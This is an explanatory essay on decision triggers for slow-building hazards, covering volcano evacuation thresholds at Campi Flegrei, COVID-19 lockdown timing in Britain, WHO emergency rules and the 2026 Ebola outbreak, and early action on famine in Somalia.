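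At Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, officials evacuated people in stages, starting with those closest to the summit and widening the zone as the signs of an eruption grew stronger. Most people in the danger area had left before the great eruption of 15 June. Staging limited the disruption a false alarm would cause. If the unrest had died down in May, only the people nearest the volcano would have left home unnecessarily. Staging worked because the signs built up over weeks, which gave officials time to widen the zone.

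The three cases influenced later officials in different ways. Guadeloupe became a well-known example of a long and costly evacuation without an eruption, which gave officials elsewhere a reason to hesitate. Officials in Colombia could have hesitated in 1985 without having Guadeloupe in mind, since the cost of emptying a town for months was plain enough.

After Armero, the same hesitation was harder to defend. PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability* reports that nobody died when Ruiz erupted again four years later, because the evacuation succeeded. In 2008 a scientist saw signs of an eruption in seismic data from another Colombian volcano, Nevado del Huila, and emergency teams were already on standby when the evacuation order came. The Armero disaster also led the United States to set up a team of volcanologists who travel to volcanoes abroad that show signs of unrest. The team worked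 with Philippine scientists at Pinatubo, and the success there gave officials a clear example of saving lives by acting on uncertain signs.

### The plan for Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei, or the Phlegraean Fields, is a caldera just west of Naples, a broad basin left by huge eruptions long ago. It last erupted in 1538. The ground there rises and sinks over years, a movement called bradyseism, and the rising phases bring earthquakes. The current rise began in 2005 and has lifted the ground by more than 150 cm, according to the Civil Protection Department's *Phlegraean Fields*.

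Italy uses four colours to describe the state of the volcano. A decree of October 2025 split yellow and orange into two levels each, making six in total. The table combines the signs in the Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) with the measures in the department's *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025).

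| Level | Main signs | Chance of an eruption | Expected duration | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: quiescent | Stable ground, hardly any earthquakes | Very low | Not definable | Monitoring and planning |
| Yellow: low unrest | Slow uplift, occasional weak earthquakes | Low | Not definable | Closer monitoring, public information |
| Yellow: medium unrest | Average uplift, frequent earthquakes, a few of magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium-low | Not definable | Exercises, stronger monitoring |
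| Orange: high unrest | Faster uplift, repeated earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 4.5 | Medium | Weeks, months or years | National emergency; hospitals and prisons move |
| Orange: very high unrest | Rapid uplift, some earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5 | Medium-high | Weeks, months or years | All sector plans for the danger zone |
| Red: pre-eruptive | Rapid uplift, very frequent earthquakes up to magnitude 5 | Very high | Hours or days | Everyone leaves |

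Scientific centres, chiefly the Osservatorio Vesuviano, the state observatory that monitors the volcano, report their measurements. The Civil Protection Department then consults the Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, and declares any change in the alert level together with the regional authorities. The alert level describes the volcano's condition, and a separate operational phase determines what the emergency services do. Only the prime minister can declare the last two phases, pre-alarm and alarm.

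About 500,000 people live in the red zone, the area that pyroclastic flows could reach. *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields*, from the Civil Protection Department, sets out a plan to move them in 72 hours. In the first 12 hours, people pack and the authorities set up traffic controls. Everyone leaves over the next 48 hours, by bus or in their own cars, following a schedule for each municipality. The last 12 hours are a margin for problems and for getting the emergency workers out. Each municipality has a partner region elsewhere in Italy that will take in those who need somewhere to stay.

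### Whether the volcano will give 72 hours

The plan takes three days, but the red level may last only hours, according to the government's own table. If people leave at a steady rate, about 10,400 go each hour between hour 12 and hour 60. Half of them, some 250,000 people, would still be in the zone if the volcano erupted 36 hours after the alarm, and 375,000 would still be there if it erupted after 24 hours. These figures don't include the time that the scientists, the commission and the prime minister need to reach a decision.

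At Campi Flegrei the evacuation has to be over before the eruption starts, because pyroclastic flows can cross several kilometres within minutes. At Armero the mud took hours to arrive, so people could have left after the eruption began. To be sure of having 72 hours, the prime minister would have to order everyone out while the alert level was still orange. But orange can last for years and may never turn red, and half a million people can't easily stay away from home that long.

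The plan deals with this partly by starting early. During the pre-alarm phase, hospitals and prisons are evacuated, and residents who want to leave can get a state grant to do so. If 200,000 people left then, the remaining 300,000 could get out in about 29 hours at the same hourly rate, and the whole evacuation would take 53 hours instead of 72. Nobody knows how many would leave early, and if the pre-alarm phase lasted a year, some would probably come back.

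Campi Flegrei's past behaviour gives some hope of a long warning before the next eruption. The Civil Protection Department reports that the ground rose by up to 19 metres in the two years before the 1538 eruption. By comparison, it rose by about 34 cm from January 2025 to November 2026. But one eruption is little evidence of what the next will look like, and it could come without such a large rise. A large rise can also be a false alarm. The ground rose by more than three metres over the two crises of 1970–72 and 1982–84, and neither ended in an eruption.

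Officials recognise that there may not be enough time to evacuate. The Civil Protection Department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025), an annex to the decree, explains that the alert table describes a gradual build-up, but the level may have to jump suddenly, even from green straight to red. According to the plan, scientists also can't predict with certainty when, how or where the volcano will erupt. Small steam-driven explosions are possible even at the present level.

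The national exercise tested the easier case, in which an orange alert comes before a red one. The Civil Protection Department's *The exercise* describes a scenario in which readings stayed high for a long time and the commission met in an extraordinary session before the level was raised to red. The authorities then tested the mobile phone alert and moved some residents. This was useful practice with the buses and meeting points, but it can't show whether 500,000 frightened people would keep to a schedule, or what would happen if an orange alert were never issued.

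### Campi Flegrei in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Major Risks Commission confirmed the yellow alert with medium unrest at Campi Flegrei, a level that corresponds to a medium-low probability of an eruption (Il Fatto Vesuviano, *Campi Flegrei, c'è l'Allerta Gialla Fase 2*, 2026).

On 31 July a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck between Pozzuoli and Quarto. It was the strongest since instruments were installed in the 1970s, according to La Mia Finanza's *Vesuvio e Campi Flegrei* (2026), and the swarm that followed lasted almost two days. By 25 August, 3,830 people had lost the use of their homes and inspectors had found 217 buildings unfit for use, according to Naples prefecture figures reported in Blasting News' *Campi Flegrei* (2026). Whether or not an eruption is coming, earthquakes are already causing the kind of damage that led officials to evacuate Pozzuoli's historic centre in the 1970s and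 1980s.

A magnitude of 4.7 falls in the second orange level of the government's table, but the alert stayed yellow. Lucia Pappalardo, director of the Osservatorio Vesuviano, explained that the rate of uplift, carbon dioxide flow and magma depth had not changed (Alto Adige, *Lo sciame ai Campi Flegrei in linea con i dati osservati finora*, 2026). The magnitude was also uncertain by 0.3 either way. Raising the level on one reading when the others were steady would have been rash.

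But the decision shows that the table is not a strict trigger. It lists signs but gives no rate of uplift and no minimum number of signs, so the experts have to weigh them each time. The signs also don't always intensify together. In February and March 2025 the ground was rising by about 30 mm a month, according to the Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Bollettino di Sorveglianza Campi Flegrei* (2025). When the strongest earthquake struck in July 2026, the rate was about 10 mm a month.

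That rate had not changed by the end of November, according to the Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026) of 1 December. The strongest earthquake of the preceding week had a magnitude of only 2.4. More carbon dioxide was flowing from the ground at Pisciarelli, one of the main gas vents, than before, but the observatory saw nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term.

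### How likely an eruption must be

Gordon Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applied the cost-loss rule to this decision. His approach asks what proportion of the evacuees would owe their lives to having left. Let c be the cost of evacuating one person, V the amount that society is prepared to spend to save one life, p the probability of an eruption while people are away, and f the share of those who stayed who would die in it. Out of every N people evacuated, the order saves pfN lives on average and costs cN. It is worth giving when

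pf > c/V.

Suppose it costs €3,000 to evacuate one person and society would spend €3 million to save a life. Evacuation is then justified if it would save, on average, at least one of every 1,000 people evacuated. If an eruption would kill a tenth of those who stayed, officials should order the evacuation once the probability of an eruption reaches 1%. At that probability, evacuating 500,000 people would cost €1.5 billion and save an average of 500 lives. An average of 99 in every 100 such evacuations would turn out to have been unnecessary.

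The threshold depends heavily on how long people stay away. If the evacuation lasts long enough to cost €30,000 a person, the probability has to exceed 10%. A longer absence also gives the volcano more time to erupt, which raises the probability, but perhaps not as fast as the cost. This makes an evacuation lasting months, as in Guadeloupe, much harder to justify than one lasting a week.

Real thresholds can be just as low. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, a study of the volcanic field around Auckland in New Zealand, draws evacuation zones using a probability of 0.00826, or about 1 in 120. At Ruiz, the 25% figure from August 1985 was far higher. If an eruption would kill half the people who stayed in Armero, evacuation would save one evacuee in eight on average, which would have justified even a very expensive evacuation. The 25% was a rough worldwide average, but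 even a tenth of it would have passed the test in the €3,000 example.

Officials need a numerical probability to use the rule. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) proposed combining numerical eruption forecasts with cost-benefit analysis, using Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei as a case study. The Italian alert table instead uses terms such as "medium-low" and gives no time period. Officials can't tell whether that term means more or less than 1% in the next month, so they can't tell from the table whether the threshold has already been passed.

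### Who takes the blame

The rule takes into account an evacuation's harms and benefits to society, but the official who signs the order also has a career to think about. If the official orders an evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt, the closed shops and angry families are the result of that decision. When an eruption comes without an evacuation order, some of the blame will fall on the volcano, the scientists or earlier governments.

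Let F be the blame an official expects for a false alarm and M the blame for a miss. Ordering the evacuation brings blame F with probability 1 − p, and not ordering it brings blame M with probability p. An official who only wanted to avoid blame would therefore evacuate when

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss would bring four times as much blame as a false alarm, this official waits until the probability reaches 20%. In the example above, the right threshold for society was 1%, so the official waits far too long. The two thresholds would match only if a miss brought 99 times as much blame as a false alarm.

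Blame can also give officials a reason to evacuate too readily, because soon after a disaster like Armero the public may forgive almost any false alarm but not a failure to evacuate in time. Officials have a similar reason to keep people away too long, since they will be blamed if they let people return and the volcano then erupts. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, accepts caution as a general principle but suggests weighing the risks explicitly when farmers and others stand to lose their livelihoods.

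One remedy is to agree on a numerical threshold before the crisis, so that officials can defend an unnecessary evacuation by showing that they followed the rule. *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) argues for quantitative, transparent rules, which others could also test. But the public would first have to accept the threshold. If it were 1%, officials would have to tell half a million people near Naples that they may have to leave home for an eruption that will almost certainly not happen.

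## Epidemics: triggers for harms that double

In an epidemic, each infected person infects others, so the number of new cases depends on how many people are already infected. As long as conditions stay the same, cases double at regular intervals. Daily cases take as long to rise from 10 to 20 as from 10,000 to 20,000, but only the second increase fills hospitals. The formula for doubling harms therefore puts the trigger far below the limit. COVID-19 showed that such a trigger is hard to use when officials learn of infections weeks late and misjudge how fast they are doubling.

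### What a death count measures

A person who caught COVID-19 in early 2020 typically felt well for about five days. Patients who became severely ill reached hospital about a week later, and those who died did so after another week or two. Testing and reporting added more days. A government that watched the death count therefore saw the epidemic as it had been roughly three weeks before.

Suppose that one infected person in 100 dies, three weeks after infection, and that ten people die today. About 1,000 people must have caught the virus on one day three weeks ago. If the epidemic doubles every six days, it has grown about 11-fold since then, and about 11,000 people are catching the virus today. If it doubles every three days, it has grown 128-fold, and the same ten deaths come with about 128,000 new infections today.

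Deaths would also keep rising for three weeks after infections stopped growing, to about 113 a day in the slower epidemic and 1,280 in the faster one. To keep deaths from exceeding 1,000 a day, a government would therefore have to act at 88 deaths a day in the slower epidemic and at 8 in the faster one, even if its measures stopped the growth in infections at once.

Positive tests give an earlier signal, but their number depends on how many people get tested. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames limited testing and poor surveillance for ministers' failure to see how far the virus had spread. Modellers can partly correct for the delays between infection, symptoms and hospital care. A UK government report describes projections that did this, but they were especially volatile when a wave was turning, when officials most need them.

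### The first weeks of 2020

The first reports of a new coronavirus in Wuhan came on 31 December 2019, and Thailand had a case by 13 January, according to a parliamentary chronology that Lowry (2021) quotes. On 22 January the World Health Organization (WHO) said there was some evidence that the virus passed between people. Its emergency committee of outside experts met that day and the next and split over whether to advise declaring an international emergency. Several members thought it was too early and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing.

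The committee met again a week later and agreed, and the WHO's director-general declared the emergency on 30 January. By then confirmed cases worldwide had risen from about 600 to nearly 8,000. Much of that increase came from laboratories catching up, so the true doubling time can't be calculated from it, but a week was long enough for the outbreak to double once or twice.

England confirmed its first two Covid cases on 31 January 2020. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Inquiry called February "a lost month", in which Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings. The Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance and isolate on 16 March, and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

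### Misjudging the doubling time

On 18 March the chief medical officer sent Johnson a paper on London's hospitals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published extracts from it. London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients already occupied more than 100. The paper forecast that the beds would be full in 15 days, assuming that patient numbers doubled every five to six days.

Two days later SPI-M-O (2020), the government's group of epidemic modellers, estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days. It also warned that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions. The table applies the trigger formula to these figures.

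| Doubling time | Days for 100 patients to become 800 | Latest point to act if measures take 14 days | Latest point to act if measures take 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9 | 31 patients | 6 patients |
| 5 days | 15 | 115 patients | 44 patients |
| 6 days | 18 | 159 patients | 71 patients |

With 100 patients and a doubling time of five or six days, ministers could believe they were just in time, provided the measures worked quickly. If the doubling time was actually three days, they were already 5 to 12 days late.

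The paper of 18 March also reported advice from SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, that it would take two to three weeks to learn how well the existing measures were working. London's beds might be full by then, so the answer could come too late to use. Hospitals increased their capacity somewhat by turning operating theatres into intensive care wards and postponing other patients' treatment.

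People still dispute when the advisers discovered their mistake. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that the modellers saw the doubling time fall to three days in mid-March, "instead of six or seven days". He said SAGE then advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. The blog julesandjames (2023) quotes this evidence but argues in another post that SAGE's minutes date the correction to 23 March. The official record fits the later date, since SAGE discussed SPI-M-O's 20 March estimate at the SAGE meeting on 23 March. Individual modellers may have suspected the mistake sooner.

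If Vallance is right, ministers hesitated for about a week after learning how fast the epidemic was really growing. According to the blog, most of that week was spent on detection and verification, so faster political decisions alone would have saved less time.

### What a week was worth

The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000, or 48%. The figure comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, according to *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026). Researchers usually make such estimates by fitting a model to the actual epidemic and then rerunning it with an earlier lockdown.

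The reduction is plausible, and even modest if infections were doubling every three days. At that rate, starting lockdown seven days earlier would have cut deaths by about 80%, assuming the size of the wave is proportional to the number of people infected when lockdown begins. Under the same assumption, a 48% cut corresponds to a doubling time of a little over seven days. One likely reason for the difference is that people had already begun to stay at home after the advice of 16 March, which slowed the spread before the law changed.

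According to Johnston, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two prominent critics of lockdowns, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They have a point about the wording. The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the number, and the UK's statistics regulator complained that this conveyed too much certainty. The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, noted that the regulator did not question the conclusions themselves. Nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier lockdown, so 23,000 is an estimate that depends on how the model represents people's behaviour. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because fewer people would have been infected by the time contacts fell.

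### Switching restrictions on and off

A week before the lockdown, Imperial College had published a plan with numerical triggers in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and Nedjati-Gilani, 2020), known as Report 9. The indicator was the number of new COVID-19 patients diagnosed in intensive care across Great Britain each week. In the plotted example, the government would impose social distancing and close schools and universities when the number reached 100, and lift both measures when it fell to 50. People with symptoms and their households would isolate throughout.

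The gap between 100 and 50 keeps the rules from changing with every small fluctuation in the count. The "on" level is low because measures take two to three weeks to affect admissions. If admissions double every five days, 100 patients a week become roughly 700 to 1,800 before the number starts to fall. For a fairly infectious virus, where each case would infect 2.6 others, the team found that 200 a week was the highest trigger that kept peak demand within the country's emergency capacity.

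A trigger based on real patients also gives some protection if the modellers have misjudged the virus. If the virus spreads faster or puts more people in intensive care than they assumed, the count reaches 100 sooner, so the measures start sooner. But when it spreads faster, cases also rise further during the delay.

In the model, restrictions were in force about two thirds of the time, assuming each case would infect 2.2 others without any measures. This cycle would have to continue until a vaccine arrived, because infections would rebound whenever the government lifted the restrictions. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether a country could keep this up for long, or whether it could reduce the social and economic harm.

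Britain's governments entered the first lockdown without a plan for leaving it, according to the Inquiry, and they were late again in the autumn. In mid-September 2020 SPI-M-O estimated that infections had recently been doubling every 10 to 20 days, and said they could by then be doubling as fast as every seven. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to add restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. If infections in Wales were doubling every 10 to 20 days, they grew to about two to three and a half times their starting level in those 18 days. In England, the Inquiry thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

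Ministers had more time in the autumn than in March and knew the virus much better, so a misjudged doubling time can't be the whole explanation. An agreed trigger might have helped by settling in advance how many patients were too many. But a government can abandon a trigger when it is reached, and many ministers would have wanted to, because the damage from the first lockdown was plain by then.

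### The case against early restrictions

Restrictions also cause harm. Social Care Today reports that the Inquiry found lockdown left "lasting scars", especially on children. The Inquiry also found that the simple message to stay at home may have discouraged people from seeking medical treatment, and that governments gave too little thought to vulnerable people whom the restrictions would foreseeably hurt. A model that counts only COVID-19 deaths omits these harms, so its lowest trigger will look best even if a slightly higher one would do less harm overall.

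People also protect themselves without orders. When they hear of full hospitals, they see fewer friends and keep their children at home, which slows the epidemic. A model that attributes the whole slowdown to the law overestimates the law's effect, and the extra benefit of compulsion may be small compared with the harm it does. Sweden relied mostly on advice and kept its younger pupils in school. In the spring of 2020 it had far more deaths per head than Norway, Denmark or Finland, but fewer than Britain. Supporters and opponents of compulsion both cite Sweden, but the comparison is weak evidence for either side because the countries also differed in how many infected travellers arrived and when.

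The weakness of relying on voluntary caution is that the public watches the same late indicators as the government. People who change their habits when deaths rise are reacting to infections from three weeks earlier. Voluntary measures work best if someone asks for them early, and the Inquiry accepts this. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the Inquiry's view that distancing and household isolation before 16 March might have avoided a lockdown. The Inquiry still rejects the view that the 23 March lockdown was wrong, because by then the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life.

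Acting late can also make restrictions last longer. Suppose infections double every three days without restrictions and halve every 14 days with them. Every three days of delay adds 14 days of lockdown to bring infections down to the same level, and a week's delay adds more than a month. Someone who cares mainly about the harm lockdowns do therefore has a reason to want an early trigger, as long as a large epidemic is really coming. That is a fairly safe assumption once a virus is spreading through a city. It is much less certain when there are a few dozen cases abroad, and it would be absurd to close schools for every such outbreak.

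### The WHO's triggers

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, have triggers for this earlier stage. A government must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. This always-notify list saves time because nobody has to judge whether the case is serious enough to report. A similar list could be used for AI incidents.

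A list can only name known diseases, and COVID-19 was new. For other events, the regulations require governments to answer four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Governments must always put a second group of diseases, which includes Ebola, through these questions.

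The WHO's director-general can then declare a public health emergency of international concern. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) explains that the event must threaten several countries through international spread and require a coordinated response. Amendments in force since September 2025, except in countries that rejected them, add a higher level called a pandemic emergency. It applies to an infectious disease that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social and economic disruption. The disease must also require faster and fairer international action involving the whole of government and society.

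The new level only partly answers the committee members who complained in January 2020 about having just two choices, because they wanted a level below the existing emergency and this one is above it. The amendments also leave a larger gap, since an emergency declaration still mostly leads to recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. Britain's lost month, for example, came after the emergency declaration of 30 January.

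The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows the same gap. The first known patient fell ill on 25 April, and laboratories confirmed the outbreak on 14 May, according to Outlook India's *Why Is DR Congo’s Latest Ebola Outbreak So Deadly*. Part of those 19 days went on testing for the wrong strain. News Ghana's *WHO Admits Ebola Epidemic Outpacing Response in DRC* explains that the first tests could detect the common Zaire strain but not the rare Bundibugyo strain behind this outbreak.

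Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May, and within two days the director-general declared an international emergency without first convening the committee, as dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports. He judged that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. Ituri, the province at its centre, already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

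Mobilisation was far slower. Later in May, health workers in the city of Bunia were following only 11% of the known contacts of confirmed patients, according to Nigeria Health Watch's *The Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Shows Why Preparedness Cannot Wait*. Cases reached 1,000 within two months of the declaration, compared with about four months in the West African epidemic of 2013–2016, according to allAfrica's *DR Congo's Ebola Outbreak Has the Potential to Become a Global Pandemic* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 4,665 confirmed cases by 12 August.

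Growth then slowed. WHO counted 8,728 cases by 6 October, with new cases steady at just under 500 a week. By 30 November there had been more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The epidemic had stopped doubling but was still adding more than 400 cases a week. Armed conflict and attacks on health workers would have hampered any response, and nobody can say how much an earlier diagnosis would have changed. But the emergency declaration, however prompt, couldn't make up for 19 days of undetected spread or for the missing contacts.

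### The unfinished pandemic agreement

WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries can't yet sign or ratify it because they haven't agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The talks missed their deadline in spring 2026 (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Member states now aim to put the annex before the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

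WHO member states disagree about what countries should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data quickly. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then have to hand over the data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines developed from it. This affects response time, because a government that expects nothing in return has less reason to send a sample on the first day, and vaccine developers can't start without the sequence.

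### A vaccine in 100 days

Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days, by which time a vaccine against a new pandemic virus should be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture.

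Even 100 days is far too long for a vaccine to stop an epidemic by itself. Cases that double every three days would double 33 times in that period, growing about ten-billion-fold, if the virus didn't run out of people to infect long before. If other measures, such as restrictions, stretch the doubling time to 30 days, cases grow only tenfold in those 100 days. A faster vaccine also reduces the time people spend under restrictions. If restrictions have to be in force two thirds of the time, as in the Report 9 example, waiting 326 days for a vaccine means about 217 days of restrictions, while waiting 100 days means about 67. Vaccinating people would add weeks to either wait.

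Developers can save time by doing much of the work before an outbreak and by manufacturing doses before they know whether the vaccine works. Manufacturing early is a pre-commitment, and a false alarm wastes money and doses. For a vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, University of Oxford scientists reused the technology of the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine and went from concept to human trial in eight weeks, according to Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*. The Serum Institute of India had already stockpiled about 620,000 doses when the first volunteer received an injection in July 2026.

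The trial to test whether the vaccine protects people took longer to start. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that researchers gave the first doses in Congo on 30 November. That was 199 days after Congo declared the outbreak, and authorisation was still some way off. WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) adds that it was unclear how long the testing would take.

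The Bundibugyo strain had caused only two recorded outbreaks before, so companies had little reason to spend money on a vaccine for it. If someone had paid for the first safety trial before 2026, doctors could probably have begun testing the vaccine in Congo months earlier, when there were hundreds of cases instead of 12,000.

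## Drought and famine: acting on a forecast months ahead

A drought usually takes months to become a famine. The rains fail, then the harvest fails, and food prices rise. Families use up their savings and sell their animals. Then people begin to die, many from diseases they would have survived if they had had enough to eat. Forecasters can see much of this coming. In southern Somalia, they gave warnings for eleven months in 2010 and 2011, but about a quarter of a million people still died.

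### Eleven months of warnings

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), funded by the US government, and the UN's Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU) were monitoring food supplies in Somalia. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes their warnings as notably early, frequent and good. Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012) counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors between August 2010 and the famine declaration.

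| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | The first warning signs appear |
| October to December 2010 | The rains fail, and deaths begin to rise above their normal level |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET issues a specific famine warning |
| May and June 2011 | The next rains are poor too; hunger and child malnutrition pass the famine thresholds |
| Early July 2011 | Surveyors start collecting figures on deaths |
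| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions; donors have given $309 million so far |
| 20 August 2011 | Donations reach $625 million |
| By late September 2011 | The UN has declared famine in four more regions |

Donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the previous seven months. Before the declaration, the warnings had almost no visible effect on funding, which stayed below the level of recent years. The aid agencies didn't increase their funding requests either.

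Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 deaths, about half of them among children under five. They combined household surveys with a statistical model for the places and months without surveys, then subtracted the deaths expected without the emergency. Surveys directly covered only about 40% of the total. Under two other estimates of normal mortality, which they trusted less, the toll could be as low as 143,000, still very large for a recent famine.

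About 43% of the deaths came before conditions met the famine criteria, according to the Global Report on Food Crises' *Timely action saves lives and money* (2023). That is roughly 110,000 of the estimated 258,000 deaths. The emergency killed more than 40,000 people in May and June 2011 alone, when hunger and malnutrition had already passed their thresholds.

### Why a death rate makes a late trigger

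The word "famine" has a technical meaning in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale for comparing food crises. Phase 3 is called Crisis, Phase 4 Emergency and Phase 5 Famine. A fact sheet from IPC (2024) gives three thresholds that an area has to reach for Phase 5:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
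- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

In a district of 100,000 people, the last threshold is 20 deaths a day. Checchi and Robinson estimated that 5 to 8 people a day would have died in such a district without the emergency, so by the time the district meets the threshold for famine, the emergency is causing 12 to 15 extra deaths a day.

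Surveys add a further delay. Interviewers typically ask each household who has died in the past three months, which gives an average death rate for the period. While deaths are rising, that average is about six weeks behind the current rate. Suppose the daily rate climbs by 0.5 per 10,000 each month. When the survey average reaches 2, the current rate is already 2.75, and 1,800 people in the district have died over the three months, roughly 1,200 more than normal. The agencies still have to analyse the survey, raise money and deliver food.

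Hunger and malnutrition figures give an earlier warning. In 2011, both had crossed the famine thresholds by May and June, but analysts couldn't declare a famine until they had the death rate, according to a FEWS NET adviser quoted in The World (2013). Analysts can now classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if two of the thresholds have clearly been reached and the third probably has. This helps when figures are missing, but analysts must still believe that people are dying at the famine rate.

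The fighting that causes hunger often also prevents the collection of data on deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Hunger deaths aren’t simply about famine or no famine* notes that authorities in South Sudan and Yemen have not permitted countrywide data collection. A government can therefore avoid the word "famine" by blocking surveys.

In *Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter to *The Lancet*, L.H. Lumey and other researchers recommend earlier indicators of famine. In the German-occupied Netherlands in late 1944, rations fell below subsistence level three months before deaths began to rise. Babies whose mothers went hungry in the last three months of pregnancy weighed 300 grams less at birth. The researchers also object to using the same death-rate threshold everywhere. Mortality among Dutch children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but according to Nutrition Insight's *Experts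 call for famine mortality measure overhaul*, this would still fall below today's threshold for young children because so few had been dying before.

Birth weight would be a useful addition where most women give birth in hospital. In rural Somalia, most give birth at home, so few babies would be weighed in time, and food prices are much easier to collect.

The strongest defence of the IPC is that donors shouldn't wait for Phase 5 before acting. On its scale, urgent action is needed from Phase 3, and it publishes "risk of famine" statements about plausible worst cases. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* reports that a classification can involve up to 100 analysts and many rounds of review. The IPC's programme manager defended this process as protection against political interference. An Oxfam adviser told Devex that the classification doesn't come too late and that donors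 need to step in earlier.

A famine declaration also lacks much of what a decision trigger needs, because it doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. According to UN News (2011), it places no binding obligations on the UN or its members. It gets results by attracting attention, and a forecast of famine can do the same. After analysts identified a risk of famine in Somalia in 2017, donors gave $1.1 billion, and a projection of famine in 2022 raised $980 million. In 2016 and from 2018 to 2021, donors gave only about half as much, although 400,000 to 600,000 Somalis were in Phase 4 each year.

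### What families lose before anyone starves

In a bad season, families eat cheaper food and skip meals, then borrow from relatives or shopkeepers. When they can't borrow any more, they sell the things they need to make a living, such as tools and breeding animals. The order varies, and many herders will go hungry for weeks to keep a cow.

A family can recover from skipped meals and a small debt after one good harvest if the hunger was mild and short. Selling what they need to earn a living does much more lasting damage. According to the Global Report on Food Crises, families in Phase 3 may already be selling important productive assets, going without health care or taking children out of school. In Phase 4, they may eat the seed for the next planting, or sell their last breeding animal, their land or their house.

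In a drought, herders have to sell more animals to buy the same amount of grain, because many of them sell thin animals at once and livestock prices fall while grain prices rise. Suppose a herder normally sells four goats to buy grain for the season. If the price of a goat halves and the price of grain doubles, the herder must sell sixteen goats to buy the same amount. A herder with twenty goats would have four left, too few to live on even if the next rains are good.

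Aid meant to protect livelihoods as well as lives therefore has to arrive before families sell their breeding animals. Suppose those sales begin four months after the rains fail, and cash takes two months to reach families. The agency then has two months from the failure of the rains to decide. A response that starts with a famine declaration misses this deadline, though it can still save many lives.

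Agencies can act early by buying some of the herders' animals while they are still healthy, which gives herders a better price and money to feed the rest of the herd. This is useless once the animals are starving. In Somalia, the time to do this was probably the first months of 2011, after the October rains had failed.

Early help can also be cheaper, because keeping a family's goats alive costs less than feeding the family after the goats have died. The Global Report on Food Crises cites a modelling study of Wajir county in Kenya, which put the total cost of a late response to a severe drought at $257 million for 367,000 people, or about $700 each. Such estimates depend on assumptions about prices and herd losses.

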